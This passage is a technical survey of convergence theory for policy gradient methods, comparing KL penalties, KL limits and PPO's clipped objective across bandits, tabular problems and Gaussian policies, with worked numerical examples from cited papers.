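Plain softmax policy gradient has no importance weights, so sampling a rare action cannot cause a huge jump in its score. If the algorithm draws an action with probability π and sees reward Y, it raises that action's score by η(1 − π)Y, where η is the step size. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives a 1/t convergence rate for a very small constant η, about 0.000008 with ten actions, rewards of size at most 1 and a gap of Δ = 0.1 between the two best actions. Later work found a flaw in the argument, and correcting it probably makes the guarantee slightly weaker. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves convergence to the best action for any constant step size, but convergence may take too long to be useful.

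Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, found a sharp threshold for two actions. If η is slightly below Δ, regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds T. If η is slightly above Δ, regret on some bandits grows as a power of T. In the hard case, the better action gives a reward of 1 or −1 with mean Δ, and the other always gives 0. A run of −1 rewards makes the better action look worse, and with a larger η, a shorter run is enough for the policy to stop choosing it.

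In a test with a gap of Δ = 0.1 and 10,000 runs of 20,000 rounds each, the share of runs that did worse than choosing at random was 0.06% for η = Δ/2, 0.5% for η = Δ, 3.6% for η = 2Δ and 15.5% for η = 5Δ. If the gap is unknown, setting η to √(log T/T) keeps regret below the order of √(T log T) for two actions. Baudry and colleagues proved that with more than two actions, η must also shrink in inverse proportion to the number of actions to guarantee logarithmic regret on every bandit.

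The step size can need to be smaller still. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time approximation with two nearly equal good actions and many very bad ones. As the policy moves away from the bad actions, noise pushes it towards one of the two good ones, effectively at random. Unless η is of order Δ² or smaller, the expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This is consistent with convergence for every step size, because the number of bad actions in the construction grows with the logarithm of the horizon, and the policy may recover only after the horizon ends.

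Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, also proved an upper bound for discrete rounds. For k actions and n rounds, regret is at most of order k log(k) log(n)/η if η is at most Δ²/(120 D log(nk)), where D is the gap between the best and worst actions. With ten actions, Δ = 0.1, D = 1 and a million rounds, η can be at most about 0.000005. Regret cannot exceed one million in this case, but the bound is about 60 million even if its unspecified constant is set to 1. The bound becomes informative only for much longer runs.

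### A KL limit and a KL penalty under noise

TRPO replaces the KL penalty with a fixed limit on the KL. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Hao and colleagues, 2021) showed that this change matters when rewards are noisy, even if the algorithm solves every update exactly.

Their bandit has two actions with mean rewards of Δ/2 and −Δ/2, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In each phase the algorithm draws τ actions, estimates the gap between the two means and updates the policy. The KL penalty gives

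log-odds of the better action = η × (sum of all the estimated gaps so far)

The constrained update uses only the sign of the latest estimate and moves as far as the limit allows. Suppose the better action has probability 0.99 and the estimated gap is −0.1. With a limit of 0.1 on KL(old ‖ new), the constrained update lowers the probability to 0.872, and an estimate of −10 would have the same effect. The penalised update with η = 1 lowers the probability only to 0.989.

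For a limit of δ, Lazić and colleagues proved that the constrained update's expected regret per draw, after the first phase, is at least

(Δ/2) × Φ( −√τ Δ/(2σ) ) × (1 − e^(−δ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Φ is a lower bound on the chance that a phase's estimate has the wrong sign. With Δ = 0.5, σ = 1, τ = 20 and δ = 1, this chance is at least 13%, and the bound is 0.021 per draw however long training lasts. Total regret is therefore linear in the number of draws.

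Averaging helps the penalised update. If each phase draws both actions equally often, one estimate has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.45. The average of 100 independent estimates has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.045, so it is extremely unlikely to have the wrong sign. Lazić and colleagues cite a regret bound of order T^(3/4) for T draws, or √T if each phase also uses all earlier data. In their runs of 100 phases, the penalised update converged in every setting, while the constrained one kept oscillating even with Δ = 1. The lower bound assumes a fixed limit, so it does not apply to a limit that shrinks during training.

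The design makes unseen actions less of a problem than usual. If a phase never draws one of the actions, that action's estimated mean is 0, which lies halfway between the two true means. Even a phase that draws only the worse action therefore tends to give an estimated gap with the right sign. If the mean rewards were 1 and 2 instead, an unseen better action would look worse than the other, and the penalised update could also commit to the wrong action. So the experiment shows that the penalty handles noise better, but not that it solves the exploration problem.

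### Learned value estimates

Most practical algorithms keep a critic, a learned estimate of action values that carries over between updates. An action missing from the latest batch then keeps its previous estimate instead of defaulting to zero. That estimate may be out of date, though, because action values change with the policy.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates*, analyse regularised policy mirror descent for finitely many states and actions, with a critic that makes one temporal-difference update from a small batch after each policy update. Earlier analyses of mirror descent with a fixed regulariser usually required accurate values before every policy update. Those based on samples often assumed a generative model, a simulator that the algorithm can query at any state and action, so no action has to remain unseen.

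Chen and colleagues need only one continuous run of experience from a behaviour policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of transitions needed to come within ε of the best regularised value is of order

1 / ( (1−γ)⁵ σ_min ε )

where σ_min is the behaviour policy's long-run frequency for the state–action pair it visits least. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 100 pairs visited equally often, this is about 10⁸. If one pair occurs only once in a million steps, it rises to 10¹². The bound also requires that the behaviour policy keep trying everything, whatever the learned policy comes to prefer. PPO collects data with the policy it is training, so the actions it abandons become ever rarer in its data.

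A language model has too many possible responses to try them all. Huang and colleagues instead rely on C being small, where C is the average number of attempts the base model needs to get an optimal response. If rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no baseline, the sampled policy gradient is zero for any batch without a correct response. Huang and colleagues compare policy optimisation with drawing N responses from the base model and keeping the best one. This method misses an optimal response with probability at most C/N. If C is 6, drawing 600 responses per prompt reduces that probability to at most 1%.

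With anchor resets, the guarantee for PPO without clipping holds without separate exploration. It assumes linear rewards, so the reward for each sampled response also gives information about responses with similar features. Without such structure, a sampled reward gives no information about responses the policy did not produce.

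## Why clipping does not inherit the guarantee

The convergence proofs rely on the KL penalty, which gives each update a definite target, the exponentially reweighted old policy. PPO's clipped objective has no such target. Even with exact advantages and separate probabilities in every state, maximising it exactly can leave the policy permanently worse than the best one. Most convergence results for clipped PPO assume very small steps or a separate limit on the KL.

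### The gradient by sign of advantage

The clipped objective averages min( r Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ) over actions sampled from the old policy, where r is the probability ratio. For an action with a positive advantage, this equals Â × min(r, 1 + ε). For a negative advantage, it equals Â × max(r, 1 − ε). Differentiating shows which samples still affect the policy:

| | r below 1 − ε | r within the interval | r above 1 + ε |
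|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | full gradient | full gradient | zero |
| Negative advantage | zero | full gradient | full gradient |

If a good action has lost probability, or a bad one has gained it, the gradient is r Â ∇log π_θ(a|s), the same as without clipping, so the objective still corrects the mistake. If a good action has gained too much probability, its gradient is zero, and the objective does not reduce that probability.

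Noise in the advantage estimates can bring an action's ratio back down after it exceeds 1 + ε. An action that occurs several times in a batch can have estimates of both signs, and above 1 + ε only the negative ones contribute to the gradient. This effect comes from errors in the estimates, so it disappears as they become more accurate.

Every round starts with r = 1, where the clipped gradient equals the plain policy gradient and the KL penalty's gradient is zero, so neither clipping nor the penalty can limit the first step, however large it is. The two objectives differ from the second step onwards. The reverse-KL gradient multiplies each sample's ∇log π_θ by r(Â − β log r), so a ratio that has grown too large reduces the weight or reverses its sign. Hsu and colleagues use this to explain why the penalty helps in one of their tests with continuous actions, where the KL term pushes the policy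 back towards the old one after an excessive step, before the next batch. They justify the penalty more generally by its link to mirror descent and the guarantees that follow from it.

### Many policies share the highest score

Take a uniform policy over four actions with advantages 0.1, 0.9, −0.5 and −0.5, and let ε = 0.2. The clipped objective increases as each of the first two probabilities rises to 0.3 and as each of the last two falls to 0.2, then stays constant beyond those points. The table compares several policies.

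| New policy | Clipped objective | Average advantage | Reverse-KL objective, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) | 0.100 | 0.340 | −0.435 |
| (0.3, 0.7, 0, 0) | 0.100 | 0.660 | −0.115 |
| (0.231, 0.515, 0.127, 0.127) | 0.093 | 0.359 | 0.178 |

The policies in the first three rows all maximise the clipped objective, as does every policy that gives the first two actions at least 0.3 each and the last two at most 0.2 each. The one that training reaches depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the order of the samples. The last row is the KL target, the only policy that maximises the reverse-KL objective.

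The clipped objective also loses information about how good the actions are. The second action is much better than the first, yet the objective stops rewarding further increases at the same probability for both. The KL target, by contrast, multiplies the odds of the second action against the first by exp(0.8), about 2.2.

Under clipping, an action's probability can also keep changing once its gradient is zero. With softmax scores and small gradient steps, the second action's probability reaches 0.3 first. The remaining samples then keep lowering the scores of the two bad actions, which raises the second action's probability further.

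Because it takes a minimum, the clipped objective can never exceed the new policy's average advantage. The old policy scores zero, so with tabular policies an exact maximiser scores at least zero in every state. By the performance difference lemma, this maximiser is therefore at least as good as the old policy.

### Exact updates can still get stuck

Exact maximisation of the clipped objective works well in a bandit. If a unique best action has probability p, any maximiser must raise that probability to at least (1 + ε)p, or to 1 if that is smaller. Otherwise, moving some probability to it from another action would increase the objective, since no other action has as large an advantage. With ε = 0.2 and a uniform starting policy, the best action therefore reaches probability 1 within 26 updates if there are 100 actions, and within 38 if there are 1,000.

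With clipping, the guarantee can fail even when there are only two states. In the earlier example, "stop" earns 0.5 in state s, and "continue" leads to state t, where a good action earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. The policy initially continues with probability 0.5 and takes the good action with probability 0.001. Suppose each update maximises the clipped objective exactly, with ε = 0.2, and breaks ties by choosing the policy closest to the old one.

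| Updates | Probability of continuing in s | Probability of the good action in t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 0.280 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.591 |

The expected reward from continuing equals the probability of the good action, so continuing looks worse than stopping, which earns 0.5, until that probability passes 0.5. At the fourth update, the probability of the good action is only 0.489, and the probability of stopping is 0.864. The clipped objective rewards increases in the stopping probability up to 1.2 × 0.864, which is above 1, so its unique maximiser sets that probability to 1. After the update, continuing would earn 0.59, but the policy never continues again, so its samples contain no evidence that continuing is better. The expected reward stays at 0.5, half of what the best policy earns.

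The KL update solves the same problem. With η = 1, the probability of continuing falls to about 5% after 7 rounds, is back above one half after 15 and passes 95% after 21. Each update changes the logarithm of a probability by ηA − log Z, so it lowers that logarithm by at most 2ηρ, where ρ is the largest absolute advantage. The regret proof depends on this link between advantage and log-probability, because it means that any increase in the policy's KL distance to the comparator is offset by a gain in reward and can be reversed later. By contrast, the fourth clipped update raises the KL from the "always continue" policy from about 2 to infinity for a tiny improvement in expected reward.

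A softmax policy with finite scores gives every action a positive probability. But gradient steps towards a maximiser that gives an action zero probability can make that action so rare that it stops appearing in the data.

### The many-action test

Hsu and colleagues' evidence against clipping with discrete actions comes from a bandit with n actions. Half of the actions have a reward of 0, one has a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0.5. (The paper gives the number of 0.5 actions as (n − 1)/2, but the counts add up to n only if that number is n/2 − 1.) Each reward has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1.

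In each iteration, the algorithm draws 512 actions, splits them into 16 minibatches of 32, and goes through the whole batch 10 times with a learning rate of 0.1, for a total of 160 gradient steps. A run counts as a success if the best action has a probability of at least 95% after 50 iterations. Each setting had 20 runs, with n going from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. The final policies gave the best action a probability of either at least 95% or at most 5%.

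| Setting | Clipped objective | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 actions | success rate falls as n grows | every run succeeds |
| 100 actions | about half the runs succeed | every run succeeds |
| 100 actions, learning rate 0.001 | 85% succeed | every run succeeds (reverse KL) |
| 1,000 actions | under 10% succeed | about 30% succeed |

The result for 100 actions is hard to attribute to chance. If clipping failed in exactly 10 of its 20 runs and the penalty in none, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 2,300 comparisons. At the lower learning rate, 3 failures against none is weak evidence, because chance would produce a difference that large 23% of the time. Standard benchmarks could not have shown the problem, because the Atari games in OpenAI's Gym have only 3 to 18 actions.

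The paper gives neither the clipping threshold nor the penalty weight used in the test, so the two methods may have taken steps of very different sizes. The penalty weight also affects which runs count as failures. With β = 3, the value in the paper's robotics experiments, exact KL updates without rescaled advantages would need 42 iterations to reach 95% with 100 actions and 55 with 1,000. A run with 1,000 actions could then fail to reach 95% because it was slow, even if it was moving towards the right action.

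### Does sampling explain the failures?

Hsu and colleagues' explanation is that some iterations sample only actions with reward 0 or 0.5. The clipped update then raises the probability of the 0.5-reward actions by the full 20% or so that clipping permits, which makes the best action less probable and so more likely to be missed again.

At the start, this describes minibatches much better than whole iterations. With 100 equally likely actions, a batch of 512 samples lacks the best action with probability 0.99^512, or about 0.6%, and contains it about five times on average. A minibatch of 32 lacks it with probability 0.99^32, or about 72%. But each pass goes through the whole batch, so if the steps are small, the 16 minibatch updates add up to nearly the same change as one step on all 512 samples, and it hardly matters that most minibatches lack the best action.

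Lowering the learning rate cut failures from about half the runs to 15%, even though it does not change how often the best action is missing at the start, so step size must be part of the explanation. With large steps, the first few minibatches can move the policy a long way before the best action appears. The original explanation becomes more accurate later, because about 60% of whole batches miss the best action once its probability has fallen to 0.001.

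Missing actions also affect the KL version, so something else must explain the difference between the methods. The most likely explanation is that clipping discards the size of an advantage once a ratio reaches the threshold. Suppose the zero-reward actions have almost disappeared and the best action has a probability of 2%. The average reward is then about 0.51, so each action with reward 0.5 has a true advantage of −0.01. With noise of 0.1, about 46% of its advantage estimates are positive even if the baseline is exact. These estimates are small, so they cause only small changes under the KL penalty. Under clipping with large steps, they can move a mediocre action's ratio as far as a large advantage moves the best action's ratio. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not isolate the effect.

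### What the theorem predicts for this test

Hsu and colleagues present the test as a case where clipping fails "inside the regime of existing theoretical guarantees" for the KL version. The test does meet the theorem's conditions, but the guarantee is too weak to explain the KL version's success. With ρ = 1 and K = 50 iterations, the tuned bound on the average shortfall is

2√(log 100 / 50) ≈ 0.61

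A policy that always chose an action with reward 0.5 would have a shortfall of 0.5, which is within the bound. It takes at least 74 iterations for the bound to rule out such a policy. Sampling loosens the bound slightly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the baseline is 1, importance-weighted estimates from 512 draws multiply the quantity under the root by 1 + 100/512, which raises the bound to 0.66.

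With η = 1, the sharper bandit bound derived earlier, log|A|/(ηK), guarantees that exact KL updates end within 0.092 of the best reward. But exact clipped updates with ε = 0.2 also succeed in this bandit, within 26 rounds, so the difference in the experiment must come from sampling and the optimiser. The theorem covers these only through its error allowance α, which nobody has calculated for this test. The results are good evidence that the KL penalty is more robust here, but they don't test the theorem.

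Hsu and colleagues note that the KL version's failures with 1,000 actions do not contradict the regret bound, because the best action is unlikely to appear in the samples. A uniform policy misses it in 60% of batches. Even with exact payoffs, the failures would not contradict the bound, because its tuned value for 1,000 actions is 0.74.

### Global guarantees for idealised clipping

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, prove a positive result for the clipped objective by writing it as the average advantage minus a penalty:

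E_new[A] − E_old[ max( 0, (r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)) A ) ]

The penalty, called a drift, is never negative. It is zero whenever all the ratios lie within the clipping interval, so its gradient is zero at the old policy. The theorem shows that with any drift that has these properties, the policies never get worse and their values converge to the optimum. The main idea is that if some action has a positive advantage, a small enough move towards it leaves the drift at zero, so the update cannot stop at a suboptimal policy. The theorem assumes exact advantages and exact maximisation over all possible policies, and it gives no convergence rate.

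The two-state trap is consistent with this theorem because the theorem's objective uses the term E_new[A], which includes actions that the old policy never takes. At the fifth update in the trap, this objective would include the full advantage of continuing, and maximising it would switch the policy to that action. An average over the old policy's samples leaves that action out. The two forms agree only while the old policy gives every action some probability, and exact clipped updates can reduce an action's probability to zero.

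Nai-Chieh Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, avoid this by changing the optimiser. They search for the new policy with mirror-descent steps, then fit a neural network to the result by regression. Each step multiplies probabilities by exponential factors, so no finite number of steps can reduce an action's probability to zero. For a PPO-Clip variant with wide neural networks, they prove that the best policy from T iterations approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T. The result therefore applies to a method that combines clipping with the KL geometry, rather than to standard PPO, which takes ordinary gradient steps. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip*, also complain that the many technical constants in Huang and colleagues' result make it hard to interpret.

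### Stationary points

Most results for ordinary gradient steps guarantee only an approximately stationary point, where the gradient of the expected reward is close to zero. Jin, Li and Wang prove such a result for general policy parameterisations in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip* (2023). Liu and colleagues have since called the algorithm in that paper a significantly simplified variant of PPO, but Su, Liu and colleagues say in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) that it keeps the clipping and the multiple updates per batch.

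A stationary-point guarantee is compatible with the failed runs in the many-action test because it bounds only the gradient, which can be very small even when the policy favours the wrong action. Suppose a softmax policy gives probability 0.99 to an action with reward 0.5 and the remaining 0.01 to the best action, which has reward 1. Its squared gradient norm is only about 0.00005, but its expected reward is 0.495 below the best possible.

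### Fixed KL penalties and very small steps

Liu and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee than stationarity by adding a KL penalty towards a fixed anchor. They assume exact gradients, tabular softmax policies, training that can start in any state, and a strict limit on the total step size in each round. Their method also includes the penalty in the advantages, whereas Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a PPO variant common in language-model training, adds it separately.

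If training starts from the anchor and uses a forward-KL penalty, the gap to the best penalised objective shrinks geometrically. The forward KL becomes infinite if any action's probability falls to zero, and the penalised objective never gets worse during training, so every probability must stay above some positive floor. This floor prevents the gradient from vanishing anywhere except at the optimum.

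For a uniform anchor over 100 actions, the proof's value for that floor is at most 100^(−100), or 10^(−200), and the convergence rate contains the square of this value. The theorem therefore guarantees a tenfold reduction in the gap only after more than 10^400 rounds. Training may be much faster than this bound guarantees.

The reverse-KL penalty stays finite when an action's probability falls to zero, so it provides no such floor. Liu and colleagues prove that the gradient still tends to zero. They obtain a geometric rate only if training starts close enough to the optimum that every policy with an equal or better objective than the starting policy keeps its probabilities away from zero. The forward KL is therefore preferable here, although theoretical work usually favours the reverse KL. The mirror-descent proofs, which assume a moving anchor and exact updates, need the reverse KL, but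 here the penalty has to keep ordinary gradient steps away from policies that give some action zero probability.

The limit on step size explains why the theorem can hold despite the failures of clipping. Let A be the largest absolute value of the penalised advantage, and λ the weight of the forward-KL penalty. With ε = 0.2, the inequalities in the proof imply that, throughout a round,

|log r| ≤ (A + 2λ) / (34.2A + 2λ)

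If λ is no larger than A, every ratio stays within 9% of 1. Clipping starts at 20%, so it never takes effect. In this range the theorem effectively covers penalised policy gradient with several small steps per round, and it gives no information about runs in which clipping is active.

### Data reuse and learned critics

*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt et al., 2026) analyses PPO's repeated passes over each shuffled batch as policy gradient with extra, slightly wrong steps. The first step on a batch follows the true gradient. Later steps use old data, and their error grows at most in proportion to how far the parameters have moved since the batch was collected.

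With exact gradients, C batches and K steps per batch, their bound on the smallest squared gradient norm is

2Δ/(ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6

where Δ is the initial gap to the best reward, η is now the learning rate, R measures how fast the error grows, and G limits the size of the gradients. Going from one step per batch to ten divides the first term by 10, but adds 28.5 η²R²G². If the learning rate is very small, the exchange is worthwhile, because the extra steps need no new data. If the learning rate is already well chosen, they can do harm. Döring and colleagues give the example of maximising −x², where gradient ascent with the right step size arrives in one step and any further biased step moves away.

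Sampled data adds further terms for noise, which shrinks with larger batches, and for errors in the advantage estimates. More training does not remove either. Döring and colleagues also use a simpler form of clipping, which drops the gradient of any sample outside the interval, whatever the sign of its advantage. If an action's probability has moved too far in the wrong direction, their version does not correct it until the next batch. They describe the constants as huge and offer the result as a guide to PPO's structure, not as practical advice.

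Su and colleagues keep PPO's sign-dependent clipping and add a critic that learns at the same time as the policy. Errors in the critic distort the policy's updates, and each policy update changes the values the critic has to learn. For finite problems in which the critic stores a separate value for each state, they give a schedule under which the bounds on both the gradient and the critic's error shrink as T^(−2/5), where T is the number of updates, so reducing these bounds tenfold takes about 316 times as many updates.

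Su and colleagues assume that every relevant action keeps at least a fixed minimum probability, and that the average KL from the policy that collected the data stays within a set budget at every step. These assumptions exclude the collapse that Hsu and colleagues observed, but clipping does not ensure either of them. Su and colleagues also assume that the critic can represent the true values.

All of these bounds get worse as the clipping interval narrows, because the proofs treat clipping as an error in the gradient that other assumptions must keep small. Liu and colleagues' analysis requires smaller steps, Döring and colleagues' bound has an error term proportional to 1/ε, and Su and colleagues' has one proportional to (1 + 1/ε)². Halving ε from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies that last factor by about 3.4. The proofs show that PPO can converge despite clipping, but they do not establish whether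 clipping helps.

### Clipping together with a KL penalty

Huang and colleagues do find a benefit from clipping. Their algorithm, PPO-Lite, combines the clipped objective with a reverse-KL penalty towards the latest policy, and resets this anchor after every batch. It resembles the published recipes for DeepSeek's models and ProRL. In the analysis of PPO-Lite, the penalty determines the target of each update, and clipping limits the number of samples needed to reach it.

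Clipping helps because rare responses can distort the unclipped estimate. Suppose a response has probability 0.0001 under the old policy and 0.1 under a candidate policy, so its ratio is 1,000. If it appears once in a batch of 1,000, the unclipped estimate counts its full reward, which is ten times its true contribution. A policy can then look good because one rare response happened to be sampled. Clipping caps the weight on positive rewards, so the necessary batch size depends on the chosen thresholds rather than the largest ratio that occurs in training.

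The thresholds must be wide enough not to clip the KL target's ratios. If rewards lie between −R and R, these ratios lie between exp(−2ηR) and exp(2ηR), and PPO-Lite clips at exactly those two values. The target then remains the best policy, because clipping never raises any policy's objective and does not change the target's.

With η = 1/R, as in the theorem, the interval runs from 0.135 to 7.39, far wider than PPO's usual 0.8 to 1.2. To keep an upper limit of 1.2, η would have to be at most 0.091/R. This requires a penalty eleven times as strong and, by the theorem, eleven times as many rounds.

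In the four-action example, thresholds set by ε = 0.2 are too narrow. With a reverse-KL penalty of weight β = 1, the combined objective has a single maximiser, (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). The penalty removes the ties, but the actions with advantages 0.1 and 0.9 still get equal probability. With Huang and colleagues' thresholds, the maximiser is the KL target.

Their guarantee for PPO-Lite requires a number of samples that grows as 1/ε³, the same rate as for PPO without clipping, but ε is now the allowed shortfall in reward. It does not require log-linear policies, but every exact target must belong to the policy class. It also assumes that the algorithm can compute the KL penalty exactly and solve each round's clipped problem to high accuracy. Huang and colleagues do not analyse any optimiser that could do this while clipping is active, because the objective has kinks at the thresholds. Their guarantee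 is complete for log-linear policies, but in that case the KL penalty already keeps the ratios inside the interval, so clipping has no effect.

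## Gaussian policies and other policies over continuous actions

A Gaussian policy over continuous actions has a mean and a standard deviation that can depend on the state. Hsu and colleagues point out that the convergence guarantee for the KL penalty does not extend to these policies, so replacing clipping with the penalty is not enough to guarantee that they converge.

Continuous actions create two obstacles to a convergence guarantee. The KL divergence between a policy that always takes the single best action and any policy that spreads its probability over an interval is infinite, so the regret bound is infinite too. Gaussians are also not closed under mixture, so projecting onto them can undo the progress made by reweighting. The infinite divergence is easy to work around if nearby actions have similar advantages. The lack of closure is more serious because it can leave the policy stuck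 at a poor action even when every update is exact.

### The infinite starting distance

The regret bound contains KL(p ‖ π_0), where p is the comparator policy and π_0 is the initial policy. If π_0 is uniform over a finite action set A, this term is at most log|A|. When the actions are bins of an interval, log|A| grows without limit as the bins get finer. If π_0 is uniform over the interval itself, the KL is infinite for a comparator that always picks the same point.

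The remedy is a comparator that spreads its probability over a small interval around the best action. Suppose the actions fill an interval of length B, the initial policy is uniform, and the comparator is uniform over a subinterval of length wB that contains the best action. The KL is then log(1/w). If the advantage changes by at most L per unit of action, the comparator's expected advantage is at most LwB below the best action's. Halving the subinterval halves this bound and adds only log 2 to the KL. In d dimensions, shrinking the region by a factor w in every direction gives a KL of d log(1/w).

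Li and colleagues set w = 1/K. For a convex set of actions with diameter B, and estimated action values between 0 and V that change by at most L per unit of action, they bound the average regret in a state by

V √( d log K / (2K) ) + LB/K

With V = L = 1, B = 2 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.022 for one action dimension and 0.089 for 17, as in the simulated Humanoid task. The bound applies to exponential reweighting of whole densities, which are not restricted to Gaussians or any other policy class.

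Another remedy is to reward entropy. *Convergence of an actor-critic gradient flow for entropy regularised MDPs* (2025) notes that the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the initial one is finite only if the optimal policy has a density with respect to the initial one, and that guessing such an initial policy is unrealistic. With an entropy reward, the optimal policy covers all actions, so an initial policy that also covers them is enough. However, the entropy reward changes the objective, as any fixed anchor does.

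### The update as a proximal-point step

To isolate the effect of the policy class, take a single state and a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation σ, so that only its mean m can change. Let J_σ(m) be the policy's average reward. It is the reward function smoothed by a Gaussian window centred at m, or a convolution, as *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) describes it. The KL-penalised update then simplifies:

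1. The average advantage of the new policy is J_σ(m) − J_σ(m_old).
2. The KL between two Gaussians of equal width is (m − m_old)²/(2σ²), in either direction.
3. The update therefore picks the m that maximises J_σ(m) − (m − m_old)²/(2ησ²).

This is a proximal-point step, which maximises a function minus a penalty on squared distance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

m_new = m_old + ησ² J_σ′(m_new)

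This update resembles gradient ascent with learning rate ησ², except that it uses the slope at the new point. The mean can stop only where the smoothed reward has zero slope. If the penalty is strong enough, the mean can stop at any local maximum of the smoothed reward, no matter how far that maximum is below the highest one.

Hsu and colleagues' test with two peaks shows the problem. The reward is

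r(a) = 1.1 exp(−1.2(a + 2)²) + 0.9 exp(−0.9(a − 1)²)

plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. The better peak is at −2, and the initial policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Smoothing turns each term h exp(−c(a − b)²) into a lower, wider one with height h/√(1 + 2cσ²) and exponent −c(m − b)²/(1 + 2cσ²). For σ = 1,

J_1(m) = 0.597 exp(−0.353(m + 2)²) + 0.538 exp(−0.321(m − 1)²)

At m = 0 the better peak contributes −0.205 to the slope and the worse one +0.251, so the total is about +0.045, which points towards the worse peak. The smoothed reward has a local maximum of 0.57 near m = 0.77 and a global maximum of 0.63 near m = −1.82. The lowest point between these maxima is near m = −0.32, so a policy that starts to the right of it moves towards the worse peak.

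The first update with η = 1 shows how the proof fails. The comparator is the Gaussian with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, whose KL from the initial policy is 2. Reweighting lowers the KL to just under 1.95, but projecting back onto Gaussians moves the mean to 0.05 and raises the KL to 2.10. The same thing happened with the two independent choices. If the policy could be any density, it would put more probability around the better peak than around the worse one after nine updates, and more than 99.9% around the better peak after 50.

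An exact Gaussian update would jump to the better peak if η were above about 18, but gradient ascent on the same objective would still climb the nearer peak.

In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, clipped PPO with a Gaussian policy settled near +1, the worse peak. They attribute this to the initial policy putting more of its probability there. The slope calculation supports their explanation, and sampling noise is not needed to explain the direction. With 512 samples and an exact baseline, the standard error of the slope is about 0.015, a third of the slope itself.

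However, the test could go either way when the standard deviation can also change. At the start, the exact slope of the average reward with respect to σ is about +0.098, so small gradient steps would first widen the policy. Once σ exceeds about 1.17, the slope at m = 0 points towards the better peak. At σ = 1.5, the smoothed reward has only one maximum, near −0.91. That action has a reward of only 0.30, but it is a good place to start narrowing the policy from. If σ then falls to 1, the mean moves on to −1.82.

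*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) describes the general trade-off in choosing the width of a Gaussian policy. A wide Gaussian can smooth away the optimum, while a narrow one leaves a rough landscape with many places where optimisation can get stuck.

### When a Gaussian policy is safe

If the reward is concave in the action, the smoothed reward is concave too, and the only local maximum is the best one. The standard bound for proximal-point steps then gives

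J_σ(m*) − J_σ(m_K) ≤ (m* − m_0)²/(2ησ²K)

where m* is the best mean. The right-hand side is KL(p ‖ π_0)/(ηK), with p the Gaussian centred at m*. This is the same as the fast bandit bound for classes closed under mixture. Concavity in the action does the work that closure did there. The bound compares the policy only with Gaussians of the same width, so any loss from the fixed width remains.

If the advantage is a concave quadratic, the width can change as well and no projection is needed. Let A(a) equal a constant minus c(a − u)², where c > 0 and u is the best action. Reweighting a Gaussian with mean m and variance σ² gives a density proportional to

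exp( −(a − m)²/(2σ²) − ηc(a − u)² )

The exponent is still quadratic in a, so the new density is Gaussian. Its precision, the inverse of the variance, and its mean are

1/σ_new² = 1/σ² + 2ηc

m_new = σ_new² ( m/σ² + 2ηcu )

The precision therefore rises by 2ηc at every step, and the mean moves towards u. For example, if c = 1, u = 2, η = 0.5 and the initial policy has mean 0 and variance 1, then after k steps the precision is 1 + k, the mean is 2k/(1 + k), and the average shortfall is 4/(1 + k)² + 1/(1 + k). After 99 steps the shortfall is about 0.01, and almost all of it comes from the remaining variance.

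Li and colleagues give the same update for several dimensions, with a matrix in place of 2c. They mention linear quadratic control as the typical application, where the action value has the same curvature in every state and the best action is linear in the state. Reweighting a Gaussian with a linear mean and constant covariance therefore produces another such Gaussian, so conflicts between states do not arise.

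### Jumps as the standard deviation shrinks

In Hsu and colleagues' other continuous test, the reward is 1 for actions between −1.0 and −0.8 and 0 elsewhere, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Batch size and learning rate are the same as in the many-action test. The clipped Gaussian policy first moved to the rewarded interval and narrowed quickly. After about ten iterations it drifted away, and the average reward over 20 runs dropped.

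The problem is easy for a policy that can have any density. Suppose the initial policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The comparator uniform on the rewarded interval earns the full reward, and its KL from the initial policy is only 2.94. With η = 1, 100 exact updates guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.03.

The failure comes from how ordinary gradient steps act on a narrow Gaussian. Apart from a constant, the log-density of action a is

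−log σ − (a − μ)²/(2σ²)

Its derivatives, called the score, determine how strongly a sampled action affects each parameter. Writing z = (a − μ)/σ for the action's distance from the mean in standard deviations, they are

- for the mean: (a − μ)/σ² = z/σ
- for the standard deviation: ((a − μ)² − σ²)/σ³ = (z² − 1)/σ

Hsu and colleagues print a single expression that subtracts the second derivative from the first. The two derivatives are with respect to different parameters and have to stay separate, but their conclusion is right. For a given z, both derivatives grow as 1/σ, and actions in the tails have the most influence. If the network outputs log σ instead of σ, the first derivative is unchanged, but the second becomes z² − 1 and no longer grows as σ shrinks.

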